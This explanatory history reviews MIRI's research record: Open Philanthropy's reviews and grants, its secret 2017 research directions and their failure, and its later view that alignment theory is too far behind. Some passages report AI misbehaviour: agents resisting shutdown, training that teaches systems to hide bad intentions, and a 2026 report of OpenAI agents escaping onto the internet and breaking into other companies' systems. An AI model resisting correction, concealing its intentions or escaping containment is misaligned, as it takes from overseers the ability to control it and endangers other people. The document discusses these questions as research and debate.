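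By the end of this exchange, the two sides mostly agreed on the mathematics. Soares agreed that neither logical uncertainty paper was compelling on its own. The important result for MIRI was Garrabrant's discovery that the obvious method for each half of the problem interferes with the other. Soares argued that the reviewers had mostly judged how hard it was to formalise these ideas, which is easier to assess than how hard it was to come up with them.

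One adviser did notice the conflict between the two methods, found it more interesting than the paper under review, and could imagine it leading somewhere. It did lead somewhere, because logical induction resolves the conflict. That supports MIRI's "sizable" grade better than anything in the two papers, but an academic who read only one of them could hardly have seen it.

### The verdict and the first grant

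Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress on agent foundations. It compared all the work it reviewed to what an "intelligent but unsupervised graduate student" might produce in one to three years, and its advisers thought a supervised student would do substantially more. It also thought the agenda had little potential to reduce risk compared with other research it might fund, though it called this conclusion particularly tentative.

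The advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. One adviser thought the HOL paper was the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but still rated it "less promising than usual" as safety research, because they expected AI systems to reason by rules of thumb rather than by proving theorems. Another rated it about as promising as other safety proposals. Both said they were not well qualified to judge its technical merit.

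An adviser who read *Inductive Coherence* pointed out that the paper's guarantees allow a system to be certain of something it hasn't proved, as long as it would correct itself with more computing time. Such a system could be dangerous if it had to act before then.

Soares answered that if a rule of thumb approximates a method that wouldn't work, the rule probably won't work well either. He thought the real disagreement was over how hard it is to align a smarter-than-human AI without a principled understanding of its reasoning, and whether basic research can change what kind of advanced AI comes first. Checking a proof can't settle either question. Soares hoped people would find MIRI's intuitions easier to judge once it had a record of solving, or failing to solve, the problems it chose.

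Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 "despite our strong reservations". It had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for four to six more researchers. It made a grant at all partly because it doubted its own verdict, since Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these topics longest, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI. Open Philanthropy also wanted more people and more varied approaches in the field, and it credited MIRI with describing the alignment problem early. Part of the money compensated MIRI for the time its senior staff had spent on the review.

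### What MIRI expected the reviewers to say

Before the reviews came in, Soares sent Beckstead probabilities for how the academics would react, which MIRI's yearly forecasts had lacked.

| Paper | Forecast: bad / meh / good | Academics' reaction |
|---|---|---|
| HOL | 25% / 65% / 10% | An important milestone |
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% / 60% / 20% | Correct, but of doubtful interest |
| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 35% / 57% / 8% | Gaps in the proof; little new |
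| *Optimal Predictors* | 40% / 35% / 25% | Very mixed |

The academics didn't use his labels, so any scoring of his predictions is rough. He was about right on *Inductive Coherence*, too pessimistic about HOL and probably a little too optimistic about *Asymptotic Convergence*. He had also said he would be quite surprised if reviewers found serious technical flaws.

MIRI also predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress, unless they had time for much more discussion. If that is true, the lukewarm reviews are weak evidence about MIRI's progress, but an ordinary outside review could also hardly ever count against MIRI.

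Yudkowsky's advance comments have the same problem. He wrote that difficult-looking mathematics is a sign that MIRI is "flailing around", and that the ideas that eventually prove useful will have cores so simple that a reviewer thinks, "Oh I could have thought of that." Some important ideas are this simple, but so are many unimportant ones, so a reviewer who finds an idea boring can't conclude from that whether it is important.

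### Cotton-Barratt's objection

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, first donated to MIRI in late 2016. He partly shared Open Philanthropy's doubts about MIRI's agenda but called its comparison of MIRI's output to a graduate student's "bemusingly unfair". He argued that much of MIRI's achievement was to state the problems in technical terms, after which the solutions may be easy. He also thought supervised students were a poor comparison because it is much easier to fill in the details of an established field than to lay the foundations of a new one. He found it plausible that MIRI's output matched that of some of the most talented mathematics doctoral students at Oxford, but thought Open Philanthropy's wording suggested a much lower standard.

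Steinhardt replied that the reviewers had cared about theory-building as well as the difficulty of the theorems. He pointed to the academic who had asked why the properties in *Inductive Coherence* were the right ones, an objection to the paper's framing rather than its proofs. Cotton-Barratt granted that he "hadn't quite done my homework" and restated the disagreement as whether MIRI was building useful theory and explaining it badly, or didn't have much to explain. He gave MIRI the benefit of the doubt, unlike Open Philanthropy. Cotton-Barratt's objection still applies to the graduate student comparison, but it no longer supports the claim that the reviewers overlooked the theory.

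### Dewey's 25%

In 2017 Dewey, who by then led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, gave his own view of highly reliable agent design. He estimated a roughly 25% chance that it would apply to early advanced AI systems, and he put a question mark after the number.

He understood the research as a search for axioms that completely describe some aspect of good reasoning. He knew of no case in which anyone had used such a description to design a real AI system or fix a problem in one. His main example of such a description was AIXI, an ideal agent that combines Solomonoff's predictor with a rule for choosing the best action. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had told him that AIXI inspired them, but he thought this was much weaker than what MIRI claimed for its own theories. A practical system would also have to approximate the ideal, and the approximation might lose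 the properties that made the ideal attractive.

Dewey also gave weight to how few AI researchers supported the work. Poor communication could explain some of this, but the reviewers had generally described the papers accurately, and some had praised the HOL paper. He acknowledged as a counterexample that few philosophers had taken up MIRI's decision theory, though he was fairly sure it was a significant advance in philosophy. He blamed social dynamics and poor communication for this, because a few philosophers who had seriously evaluated the work thought well of it. He knew of no comparable group of AI researchers who had seriously evaluated the rest of the programme and thought well of it.

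Given both reservations, he estimated about a 20% chance that the research would significantly help people build aligned AI if it reached maturity and little other alignment work existed. He halved this to 10% because he expected another approach, training AI to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, to leave little for MIRI's theory to add. Still, he thought the chance that MIRI's researchers were closer to the truth than he was had to be higher than 1%, since they had seen the risks from AI early. He wanted funders to support the work at about its existing scale.

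Soares replied that AIXI had little influence because it mostly combines ideas the field already had. He preferred to compare MIRI's work to that of Shannon, Turing and Bayes, whose theories help people build things. Those are fair examples of what basic theory can do, but as famous successes they can't show how often such theory proves useful.

Dewey also reported that Open Philanthropy's advisers consistently found corrigibility and value specification more promising than the other research areas, and that other AI researchers were already working on both. MIRI had given itself its lowest grades for progress in these same two areas.

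### The larger grant of 2017

In October 2017, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) calls it by far the largest contribution MIRI had received. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017) cites a very positive review of logical induction as a main reason for the grant. The reviewer was interested in AI safety and had an outstanding reputation in machine learning. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone comparable who was as excited about MIRI's technical work.

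This outside praise for logical induction supports the top grade MIRI gave logical uncertainty in 2016, but it came from one person whose review isn't public. When someone later asked for details, Open Philanthropy replied that it didn't have permission to share the reviewer's identity or reasoning. Readers can therefore check the academics' criticisms of the earlier papers in detail, but not the reasoning behind this praise.

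Open Philanthropy was still sceptical of MIRI's view when it made the larger grant, given the balance of its advisers' opinions. But it had become more confident that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable", which can justify a large grant even if the research will probably fail. It also worried less about seeming to endorse MIRI, because it had since made other grants in the field. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI a further $2,652,500 and described the pros and cons much as before.

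In 2016 Gregory Lewis, a critic of MIRI, bet Carl Shulman $1,000 that Open Philanthropy's next review of MIRI would not be more favourable. The 2017 grant appears to have settled the bet. Lewis conceded, and Shulman had the money sent to MIRI.

### MIRI's goal of independent review

In July 2016, MIRI still counted independent public feedback on its agenda and early results among its unmet goals. Open Philanthropy, a funder, then chose academics to review three papers and published their reviews. This met the goal for the early results, though on the funder's initiative.

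The goal was met only in part for the agenda. Beckstead had not asked the academics about AI risk, and Open Philanthropy published its overall conclusions in 2016 without the detailed reasoning behind them. Dewey supplied much of that reasoning a year later, but he worked for MIRI's largest funder and had worked with MIRI before. The review of logical induction doesn't count towards the goal, because the goal required public feedback and that review wasn't public.

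## The 2017 research directions and the 2020 statement that they had largely failed

In October 2017, when Open Philanthropy made its larger grant, MIRI was already moving much of its effort into research it would not publish. It had begun a new set of projects that year. In its winter fundraiser, MIRI (2017) presented them as a chance to run several research programmes side by side, which it had hoped since 2015 to do once it could support a larger team. The appeal raised about $2.5 million from 358 donors, counting projected matching funds. Three years later, MIRI's leaders publicly abandoned the projects.

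### What MIRI set out to build

In the *2018 Update*, Soares traces the new directions to separate ideas from Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and himself. Fallenstein had begun a precursor to the work about three years earlier. Soares describes three themes but gives no technical details.

The most ambitious direction was to find new low-level foundations for optimization, the search for whatever scores well by some measure. Most of today's AI systems get their abilities from gradient descent, which gradually adjusts the numbers inside a neural network to reduce its errors. This can produce a capable system that nobody understands, or one whose goals differ from those its makers trained it for. Soares's example is evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but produced people who use birth control. MIRI wanted a method about as widely applicable as gradient descent, but transparent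 and possible to align from the start. It didn't have to be as fast or efficient, and Soares warned that it wouldn't be able to sort cat pictures any time soon.

MIRI also wanted to find parts of cognition that people could follow as reasoning. Early AI programs ran on hand-written rules and symbols, which are readable but work poorly in a messy world. Neural networks work far better there, but their reasoning is spread over huge quantities of numbers with no obvious meaning. MIRI hoped to get transparency without going back to hand-written rules.

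The remaining theme was to run experiments on specific alignment problems that were deeper than any yet implemented in software. Soares doesn't name the problems.

MIRI wrote much of its code in the programming language Haskell, and its researchers often thought about the code in terms of type theory. A type is a label that limits what a piece of a program can accept and return, and the computer rejects a program whose pieces don't fit. In the most expressive systems, a type can specify a property such as that a function always returns a sorted list. A program that passes the check is then also a proof that it has the property. Soares told recruits that getting clear feedback on whether their code type-checked was an attraction of the job. But the check covers only properties that someone can state, and Soares says in the same document that MIRI was still too confused to state the alignment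 problem precisely.

He also expected the new work to grow more easily, because he thought excellent engineers from many backgrounds could speed it up, whereas agent foundations had needed a rare kind of mathematician.

Soares gave outsiders no standard for judging the research's progress. He says MIRI's researchers had models of which short-term feats would indicate progress, but he doesn't list any. The aim was deconfusion, as it had been for agent foundations. He comes closest to a forecast when he says that "none of us expect this research to die soon" and that some staff hoped it would eventually open the way to the whole list of basic alignment problems.

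He did report one specific result, a solution to the original version of the tiling problem in Vingean reflection, which he had come across while working on the new directions. He promised a paper "soon", then corrected this to "eventually". The paper isn't among the write-ups that MIRI highlighted in its 2019 and 2020 updates.

### Why MIRI kept the results private

MIRI calls its policy of keeping most results private "nondisclosed-by-default". One reason for the policy was the fear of speeding up AI in general, and Soares compares two discoveries to show why such effects are hard to predict. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound to show how large the error can be. It makes no program faster, so spreading it poses no danger. Probability theory can't recognise a cat by itself either, but it was central to inventing software that can. An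 insight about alignment might resemble either one, and Soares preferred to wait to publish, perhaps for a very long time, until MIRI could tell which.

He also believed that secrecy helped people think. Researchers reported flinching away from ideas whose dangers they hadn't yet considered. They said they could think more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside the group.

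Writing for outsiders took time too, and Soares doubted that they gained much from half-formed thoughts. He compared MIRI's research to the laboratory notes of Michael Faraday, who explored electromagnetism by intuition over hundreds of pages. James Clerk Maxwell later condensed the ideas into a few equations, and most scientists could wait for Maxwell without losing much. But the example is also an argument against secrecy, because Maxwell found his equations by reading Faraday, who would have had to do Maxwell's work too if he had kept his notes to himself.

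Soares expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks, including less feedback from visitors and from researchers elsewhere, but he predicted that it would make research significantly faster overall.

*Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (Axios, 2018) described MIRI as the first organisation to stop publishing all of its findings openly. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that the step was useful if only because it would generate data about its consequences. It has generated very little, because although the projects turned out to be too slow, nobody knows how fast the same people would have worked in public.

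### "Steady progress" in 2019

MIRI blamed the slow pace of the new directions in 2018 partly on the usual difficulties of developing software, but considered the progress in line with its high expectations.

In MIRI's December 2019 fundraising appeal, Soares reported "a sense of steady progress", meaning that he felt less confused each week than the week before (MIRI, 2019). He and his colleagues would stare at an obstacle for hours and then realise that they had been thinking about it wrongly. For instance, they might notice that three seemingly unrelated problems all called for order theory, the mathematics of how things rank above or below one another. But he had expected exciting results sooner, and was disappointed by the time he had spent clearing up his own confusion. He still expected such results "reasonably soon".

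The admission deserves some weight because MIRI was asking for $1 million at the time. But as a forecast it was hard to prove wrong, because Soares gave no date and no example of a result that would count as exciting. He added that years often pass between sizeable results in this kind of research, so another year without one would not necessarily have counted against the project.

MIRI was much more exact about staff and money. It had hired eight of the ten or so researchers it wanted by the end of 2019, and a ninth was due in February, which would bring the research team to 20. It spent around $6 million in 2019, after forecasting $4.4–5.5 million. So the new directions failed while MIRI had nearly all the new researchers it wanted and was spending more than it had planned.

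### What "largely failed" meant

In MIRI's December 2020 strategy update (MIRI, 2020), Soares described the private research he had been most excited about as an attempt to find practical foundations for alignable AI that didn't depend on gradient descent. He wrote that it had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep focusing their main efforts there.

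The 2020 statement describes a decision by two people. Soares doesn't report a proof that the goal is impossible or a prototype that failed. Someone more patient might have continued with the same results, and a few of his colleagues did. MIRI had not said publicly how much hope would be enough to continue, so readers can't tell how far the project fell short.

His wording fits the search for new foundations of optimization best. It's less clear whether he also meant the work on transparent cognition and the experiments on alignment problems. In its short summary of the update, MIRI applied the phrase to the 2017 directions as a whole.

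Part of the reason was that the work was moving too slowly, given how far off Soares thought human-level AI was and how hard he thought alignment would be. This is a reasonable ground for stopping, since even sound research can be not worth finishing if it has a deadline. But he gave neither his timeline nor an estimate of how long the project would have needed, so readers with longer timelines cannot redo the calculation.

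The two reports, a year apart, don't necessarily conflict. Soares may have become less confused every week of 2019 while remaining many years from anything useful. If so, a weekly feeling of growing clarity, which was most of the evidence MIRI had offered donors, is a poor guide to whether a project will succeed in time.

Soares didn't know why the project had failed. The team might have carried it out badly, the domain might be inherently difficult, or the underlying theory might be flawed. The cause matters a great deal to anyone considering a similar project, since it would be worth a better team trying again if the execution was poor, but not if the theory was flawed. Soares and many of his colleagues still had some hope in the theory, so he probably didn't think it was the main problem.

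Outsiders can't help settle the question without seeing the work. Open Philanthropy's advisers could at least learn from the difficulties with logical uncertainty that MIRI had published, but nobody outside MIRI could learn from whatever went wrong after 2017.

After the failure, MIRI's leaders remained pessimistic about most alignment proposals, and they expected their own next research directions to differ from the popular ones.

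### Changes to staff, plans and money

Some people on the 2017 projects left MIRI because its new direction no longer suited their skills. Some stayed to try to rescue the work, and others moved to different experiments. MIRI had no replacement ready for the projects. It might support a variety of approaches, commit to an entirely new one, or use ideas from the failed projects in later plans, and it set no date for deciding.

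MIRI partly credited the change of course to its living arrangements during the pandemic. In March 2020 it had largely moved its operations to more rural areas, where many researchers lived and worked together in small groups. MIRI thought this shortened feedback cycles and led to more changes of direction, the largest being the retreat from the 2017 projects. If so, MIRI might have ended the projects sooner had its researchers worked this way earlier.

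MIRI held no formal fundraiser that winter. It still welcomed donations but preferred to make its case once its plans were firmer. It had enough money to wait, having received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy during the year, $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about $1.1 million from other donors. It expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020, exceeding its central forecast of $6.8 million mostly because of relocation and other pandemic costs. It planned to spend $6 million to $7.5 million in 2021.

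The failure changed what many researchers did but had little effect on the size of the budget. Donors gave the money in 2020 before the statement came out, so their donations can't show what they thought of it.

### The verdict did not cover agent foundations

Some readers took the statement to mean that MIRI had abandoned its mathematical work on agents. *What Are Some Alternative Approaches to Understanding Agency/Intelligence?*, a question on an online forum, assumes that MIRI had given up its main approach to understanding agency. It asks for other ideas and says that there are approaches besides the mathematical analysis of thought experiments. A MIRI employee replied that the institute was scaling back the 2017 directions but still pursuing agent foundations. The questioner then added a note distinguishing that agenda from research on agency in general.

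According to MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018), an expanded version of the agent foundations agenda remained a major focus alongside the new directions. The 2020 update names two pieces of theory as the year's most interesting public work: infra-Bayesianism, Kosoy and Alex Appel's theory for agents whose hypotheses may not include the true world, and Garrabrant's Cartesian frames.

Most models of agency begin with an agent and an environment that exchange signals over time through a fixed channel, like Alexei with his screen and controller. Garrabrant wanted to derive these features instead of assuming them. A Cartesian frame consists of a set $A$ of options for the agent, a set $E$ of possible environments, and a rule that assigns to each pair one of the possible worlds in a set $W$:

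$$\cdot : A \times E \to W.$$

The definition doesn't include time, input or output, and the same physical situation allows many frames, depending on what one calls the agent. Control and observation are then defined by which options the agent has. An agent controls a fact about the world if one of its options guarantees that fact and another rules it out. An agent observes a fact if, for any two of its options, it also has a conditional option that gives the same result as the first when the fact holds and as the second when it doesn't. For example, a driver who can see whether a bridge is open can plan to cross if it is and take the tunnel if it isn't.

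It follows that no agent can both control and observe the same fact. If the driver could both control and observe whether the bridge is open, she could adopt the plan "make sure it's closed if it's open, and make sure it's open if it's closed". The bridge could then be neither open nor closed, which is impossible. This result is small but easy to check. Garrabrant's larger aims were to describe agents made of smaller agents and to handle the order of events in time, which causes trouble when an agent can act on proofs about its own actions.

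MIRI warned that its public work was unrepresentative of its research as a whole, so these results don't show how agent foundations was going overall. The failure of the 2017 directions has some bearing on the older agenda. Soares had called the new work "quite contiguous" with it and thought that anyone who wasn't excited by logical induction probably wouldn't be excited by the new work either. MIRI's leaders had also made the new directions their largest focus. The failure of those directions doesn't refute any theorem in agent foundations, but it is a reason to be more cautious about the same leaders' judgment of which research will succeed.

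### How former staff and donors judged the secret work

MIRI's later descriptions add little about what the 2017 directions involved. After turning to policy work, MIRI called them "engineering-heavy" and said they were its primary focus from 2017 to 2020 (MIRI 2024). Outsiders can piece together the rough aims and a few of the tools, such as Haskell and order theory, but can't reconstruct any results.

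Jessica Taylor, who worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, recalls in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021) that many researchers had secret projects about which she learned almost nothing. (CFAR is the Center for Applied Rationality, which has close ties to MIRI.) Researchers were told not to ask one another what they were working on, because someone with a secret project might have to reveal that it existed. They were supposed to talk instead to an executive, who could connect people with similar projects. Secrecy may have freed MIRI's researchers to think, as Soares reported, but by Taylor's account it also cut them off from each other.

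In *Occupational Infohazards* (2021), Taylor argues that MIRI withheld the information employees and donors needed to judge its claims, and then the information they needed to judge whether the secrecy was justified. In her view, MIRI put secrecy ahead of making progress at a decent pace. She also recalls Soares telling her that the pieces needed to build human-level AI were probably already available, and encouraging her to work out how they fitted together. She cites the 2020 statement as evidence that Soares had no workable design. Soares replied that he hadn't meant to call the idea likely and had never expected either of them to produce such a design.

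The 2020 statement can't settle that disagreement, because it is about foundations for alignable AI, not whether anyone knew how to build a capable AI. Taylor also left in the year the new directions began. Her account is first-hand evidence about the rules, but it contains almost nothing about the quality of the research.

Edward Kmett, a prominent Haskell programmer who joined MIRI in 2018, was happier there. After about 16 months, he wrote that he had very much enjoyed the work and that Soares had given him a lot of freedom. He sometimes helped with the closed projects by offering software libraries or a new way to frame a problem. But his work was mostly peripheral to them, partly because some of what he wanted to do needed more outside feedback than he could get in private. He didn't say whether the closed projects were succeeding.

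Donors had even less information, and they disagreed about how to interpret MIRI's silence. Sceptics pointed out that a group with nothing worth publishing would look the same from outside as a group with valuable secrets. Supporters replied that few people had checked MIRI's work closely even when it was public, so backing the institute had always meant trusting its leaders' judgement. Most academics had indeed not checked the work closely, although Open Philanthropy's reviewers had.

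MIRI could have kept its research secret and still had it reviewed by outsiders, as the confidential assessment of logical induction in 2016 had shown. If reviewers of the 2017 directions had published their verdict and kept the details private, donors would have had a second opinion without the research being exposed. Instead, donors had to wait for MIRI's leaders to tell them that the project had failed, which they did a year after their last hopeful report.

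Soares wrote in 2018 that the risk of speeding up AI matters less if human-level AI is close, because other researchers would have little time to turn MIRI's insights into more capable systems. In 2020 he gave up on the project partly because he thought too little time remained. If he was right, this argument for secrecy had become weaker, and MIRI could have published what was left of the project at less risk than before. But writing it up would still have taken researchers away from the search for a new plan, and some were still trying to make the old one work.

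## Statements since 2021 that alignment theory is too far behind

Soares gave up on the 2017 research directions partly because he thought too little time was left. From late 2021, he and Yudkowsky said much the same of all alignment research, judging that nobody would understand alignment well enough before someone built an AI that made that understanding necessary. Their judgement combines a forecast about alignment theory with a forecast about AI, and MIRI has published figures only for the AI forecast.

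### The warnings of 2021 and 2022

In November 2021, MIRI began publishing long written conversations between its staff and other researchers, including Christiano and Shah. In the first, Yudkowsky called the situation "incredibly grim" and saw no way to fix it through hard work alone. He suggested preparing for a miracle, meaning an event that would prove part of his outlook wrong.

Yudkowsky and Christiano argued mostly about how suddenly AI would advance. Early in 2022, Christiano recorded that he gave an 8% chance, and Yudkowsky at least 16%, that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so in July 2025. Because Yudkowsky had given this a higher probability, the result is mild evidence for his judgement of AI progress, but it is not evidence about how hard alignment is.

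On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky posted *MIRI announces new "Death With Dignity" strategy*. He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment and should try to fail with more dignity, which he measured by the log odds of survival. Doubling any small chance of survival would count as one unit of dignity. No outsider could apply this standard, because nobody can measure the odds. The date also left readers unsure how literally to take him. He answered that the post was of course an April Fools' joke, and also a preview of what he might have to say later.

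Yudkowsky gave his reasons in June 2022 in *AGI Ruin*, a list of more than forty points. The central one is that the first AI able to overpower humanity has to be aligned on the first attempt, since a failure would leave nobody to try again. Methods that worked on weaker systems may stop working at that point. Yudkowsky thought alignment was possible in principle, and that if people had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, they could probably use its simple ideas to build an aligned superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, in six months. But he thought researchers lacked the century of work needed to find out which simple ideas are right.

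He also cited MIRI's own record as evidence. MIRI had tried and failed to find a coherent formula for an agent with a shutdown button, a toy problem in corrigibility. The problem is in the area where MIRI had fallen short of its forecasts in 2015 and 2016. Yudkowsky attributed the failure to a real obstacle. An agent can't pursue most goals once it is switched off, so the better it is at pursuing goals, the more reason it has to resist shutdown.

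In July 2022 Soares published *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*. He thinks the hard part is that an AI's abilities may carry over to new situations much better than its good behaviour does. He again used the example of evolution, in which people's intelligence still works in modern conditions but their desires no longer lead so reliably to children. Soares reviewed about a dozen research plans and judged that most either did not address this difficulty or assumed it would not arise. His verdict depends on his choice of difficulty, and someone who expects abilities and good behaviour to improve together would find many of the same plans relevant.

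### Christiano's and Shah's objections

Christiano answered *AGI Ruin* two weeks later, in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He agreed that people have to get the critical attempt right, but argued that they can learn from earlier failures by provoking them in weaker systems and finding out which remedies work. Soares's point about the hard part is a reply to this, because if good behaviour breaks down when abilities jump, remedies tested before the jump may not work after it.

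Christiano also rejected the argument from MIRI's record, writing that society had spent very little effort on alignment and that MIRI would probably make no significant progress on most of the problems that established research fields routinely solve. He therefore considered MIRI's failure to find a formula for corrigibility weak evidence that corrigibility is unworkable. If he is right, how much an outsider should learn from MIRI's failures depends on how good its researchers were, which Open Philanthropy's reviewers and Cotton-Barratt had disagreed about.

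Christiano concluded that nobody yet knows how hard the alignment problem is, and added that people might fail even if it turned out to be easy. His conclusion undermines Yudkowsky's confidence, but it gives no reason to expect a solution in time.

He did expect AI to help, because systems too weak to overpower anyone could still speed up alignment research, and checking a proposal is usually easier than inventing one. Yudkowsky thought alignment was an exception to that rule about checking. In *AGI Ruin* he claims that no AI could produce a plan both powerful enough to save the world and simple enough for people to check.

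Shah doubted that a finished theory was needed. In a 2019 interview with the research group AI Impacts, he gave about a 90% chance that AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even without extra effort from those who worry about the long-term future. He expected AI to improve gradually, so its makers would encounter and fix each kind of problem while it was still small. Training a system not to show signs of bad intentions may partly teach it to hide them, a point from *AGI Ruin* that applies here too.

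Events have since narrowed the disagreement between Paul Christiano and MIRI. In *Paul Christiano*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) reports that Christiano now sees a one in three chance of a superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year, if nothing slows development. Christiano also thinks that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control such a system. He hopes AIs will work out the solution while they are rapidly improving one another. He and MIRI now agree that nobody has a reliable method, but he still expects AI to supply one.

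### How the verdict can worsen while theory advances

The pessimists all judge theory by whether it is advancing fast enough to be ready when AI needs it. Theory will be late if the remaining work, at the current pace, would take longer than the time available.

Suppose that researchers have 20 years of work left and forecasters expect dangerous AI in 15 years, a shortfall of 5 years. Three years later, the researchers have done three years of work and have 17 left, but forecasters now expect dangerous AI in 5 years, seven years earlier than they first predicted. The shortfall has grown to 12 years because of the new forecast, even though the research stayed on schedule.

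More generally, suppose that over $e$ years the researchers complete $c$ years' worth of the planned work and discover problems that will take another $n$ years. Forecasters meanwhile move the arrival of dangerous AI $r$ years closer. The shortfall then changes by

$$r + n + (e - c).$$

Only $e - c$ measures whether the researchers were slower than expected. In the example, $e - c$ is zero, and the whole change comes from $r = 7$. A statement that theory has fallen further behind could reflect any of the terms, so it doesn't by itself mean that research has stalled.

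MIRI has published a poll from autumn 2023 in which most of its researchers estimated how many years it would be until AI matched humans in general. The median was 9 years and the mean was 14.6, raised by one answer of 52. No similar poll exists for how much work alignment still needs. The closest public estimate is a rough remark in *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* (2026), an online discussion, apparently by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who co-wrote *Logical Induction*. He thinks that three times all the alignment research of the past two decades would still not come close to solving the problem. At the average pace of those decades, that leaves more than 40 years of work.

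An outsider can therefore check the AI forecasts in this standard against what happens. The amount of theory still missing is a matter of expert opinion, and no one can show that the experts are wrong until someone finishes the theory.

### The growing list of problems in decision theory

In 2023 Wei Dai judged that research on updateless decision theory, which he had invented, had added to the work left by uncovering new questions. An updateless agent chooses the policy that looked best before it observed anything, where a policy is a rule for responding to anything it might observe. It also takes into account that other agents who reason the same way will choose the same policy. MIRI had presented functional decision theory, its own variant of updateless decision theory, as a clear advance.

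In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), Dai suggested that MIRI might have interested more academic philosophers by saying that the line of thought behind UDT had turned one major open problem into many. He was no longer sure that UDT was even on the right track.

One of Dai's puzzles is a one-off prisoner's dilemma in a mixed population. Most players are updateless, a few use causal decision theory, which treats the other player's move as fixed, and nobody knows which kind they are facing. Suppose two cooperators get 3 points each, two betrayers get 1 each, and someone who betrays a cooperator gets 5 while the victim gets 0. If nine players in ten are updateless and all of those cooperate, they average 2.7 points each, compared with 1 if they all betrayed. Cooperating therefore looks right for them, but the causal players betray everyone and average 4.6. Dai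 asks what it means that the supposedly worse theory does better.

Another puzzle is the commitment race. If two agents have to divide a prize, each wants to be the first to commit to taking nine tenths of it. An agent that thinks long enough to predict the other's commitment has a reason to give in to it, so agents gain by thinking less. If both commit in haste, neither gets anything. The race can take place entirely in the agents' reasoning, even if neither acts before the other.

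Dai's list also includes problems with applying the theory to people. The theory assumes an agent that gives no special value to its own place in the world, whereas humans care about what happens to themselves in particular. It also assumes that the agent can read its own source code and so work out which other agents will decide as it does. Humans can't do this, and nobody has explained how they should estimate such correlations instead. As far as Dai knew, none of the problems on his list had a definitive solution and most were wide open. He had mostly stopped working on them and turned to metaphilosophy, the study of how philosophical questions get answered.

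Dai's list is consistent with MIRI's earlier grades of "modest" for its progress in decision theory. Finding out that a question is harder than it looked counts as progress if the goal is deconfusion, but it also means that theory is further behind than it seemed.

### MIRI puts policy first

In January 2024 Bourgon, by then MIRI's chief executive, announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. MIRI would try to persuade governments to reach an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. He thought it very unlikely that alignment research could advance quickly enough to prevent human extinction. He wrote that alignment research, "including at MIRI", had not made much progress relative to what was required.

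MIRI made this decision after its hope in technical solutions fell, partly because the language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of its staff had expected. Its hope in governments had risen, because the public and policymakers took warnings about extinction more seriously than it had predicted. Bourgon still called policy efforts very unlikely to succeed, though more likely than any other plan he knew of. The change of strategy therefore doesn't show that MIRI considered the theory worthless, or even that it thought less of it than before.

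One colleague dissented in the announcement. This person thought that MIRI could contribute most through research beyond the next few years, and that its experience in agent foundations could help produce theoretical frameworks for safety standards. Soares and Yudkowsky believed that people should not attempt alignment at their present level of intelligence. They wanted humanity to find ways of making people smarter first, for instance by running human minds on computers, and to leave alignment to the smarter people.

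MIRI later said more strongly that alignment theory is too far behind. In *The Problem*, a statement of MIRI's position, Bensinger and colleagues (2025) write that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like the field's current understanding, the expected outcome is human extinction. They wouldn't rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. In their September 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare the present state of alignment to alchemy.

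*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Duncan Sabien, 2026) reviews the year after the book came out. AI agents had learned to automate software tasks that take people hours, and by March 2026 Anthropic's Mythos could hack as well as a state. Over the summer, agents at OpenAI had got loose on the internet and broken into other companies' systems. These events make the deadline look closer and suggest that companies can't reliably contain the systems they already have, but they don't show how much theory is missing.

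The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also cut its timelines dramatically that autumn. He considers superintelligence in 2027 a realistic possibility, though not the most likely outcome, and has seen no plan that would make it likely to go well. But he also warns against plans that fail if superintelligence takes longer, which is a reason to keep some slow research going even when it looks close.

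### What happened to the agent foundations group

Bourgon had announced that MIRI would continue its alignment research and expand the research team. Less than six months later, MIRI reported in its June 2024 newsletter that the agent foundations team, including Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month to work independently. Soares and Yudkowsky had set up and sponsored the team, but as AI advanced they had become increasingly pessimistic about it producing significant results in time. MIRI, which called the agent foundations work "stellar", had considered giving the team a different focus or keeping it as an independent group with its own restricted funds before deciding to part ways.

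MIRI's leaders stopped funding theory because they judged that it would be late, not because they lacked money. According to MIRI's end-of-year update for 2024, it expected to spend $5.6 million that year, within the $5.4–7.7 million range of the previous five years. It hadn't held a formal fundraiser since 2019, because large donations in 2020 and 2021 and a smaller research programme had left it with enough money.

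It is less clear whether the verdict justified that decision. A reader of the newsletter objected that the point of pausing AI is to use the extra time, so an institute campaigning for a pause should want to support the research that the pause would make possible. The leaders' plan to hand alignment over to smarter people doesn't remove the objection, since the reader pointed out that those people would benefit from as much earlier work as possible. Policy work tries to increase $T$ and theory reduces $W$, and neither makes the other pointless. The best reply is probably that MIRI had to choose where its staff and attention would do the most good.

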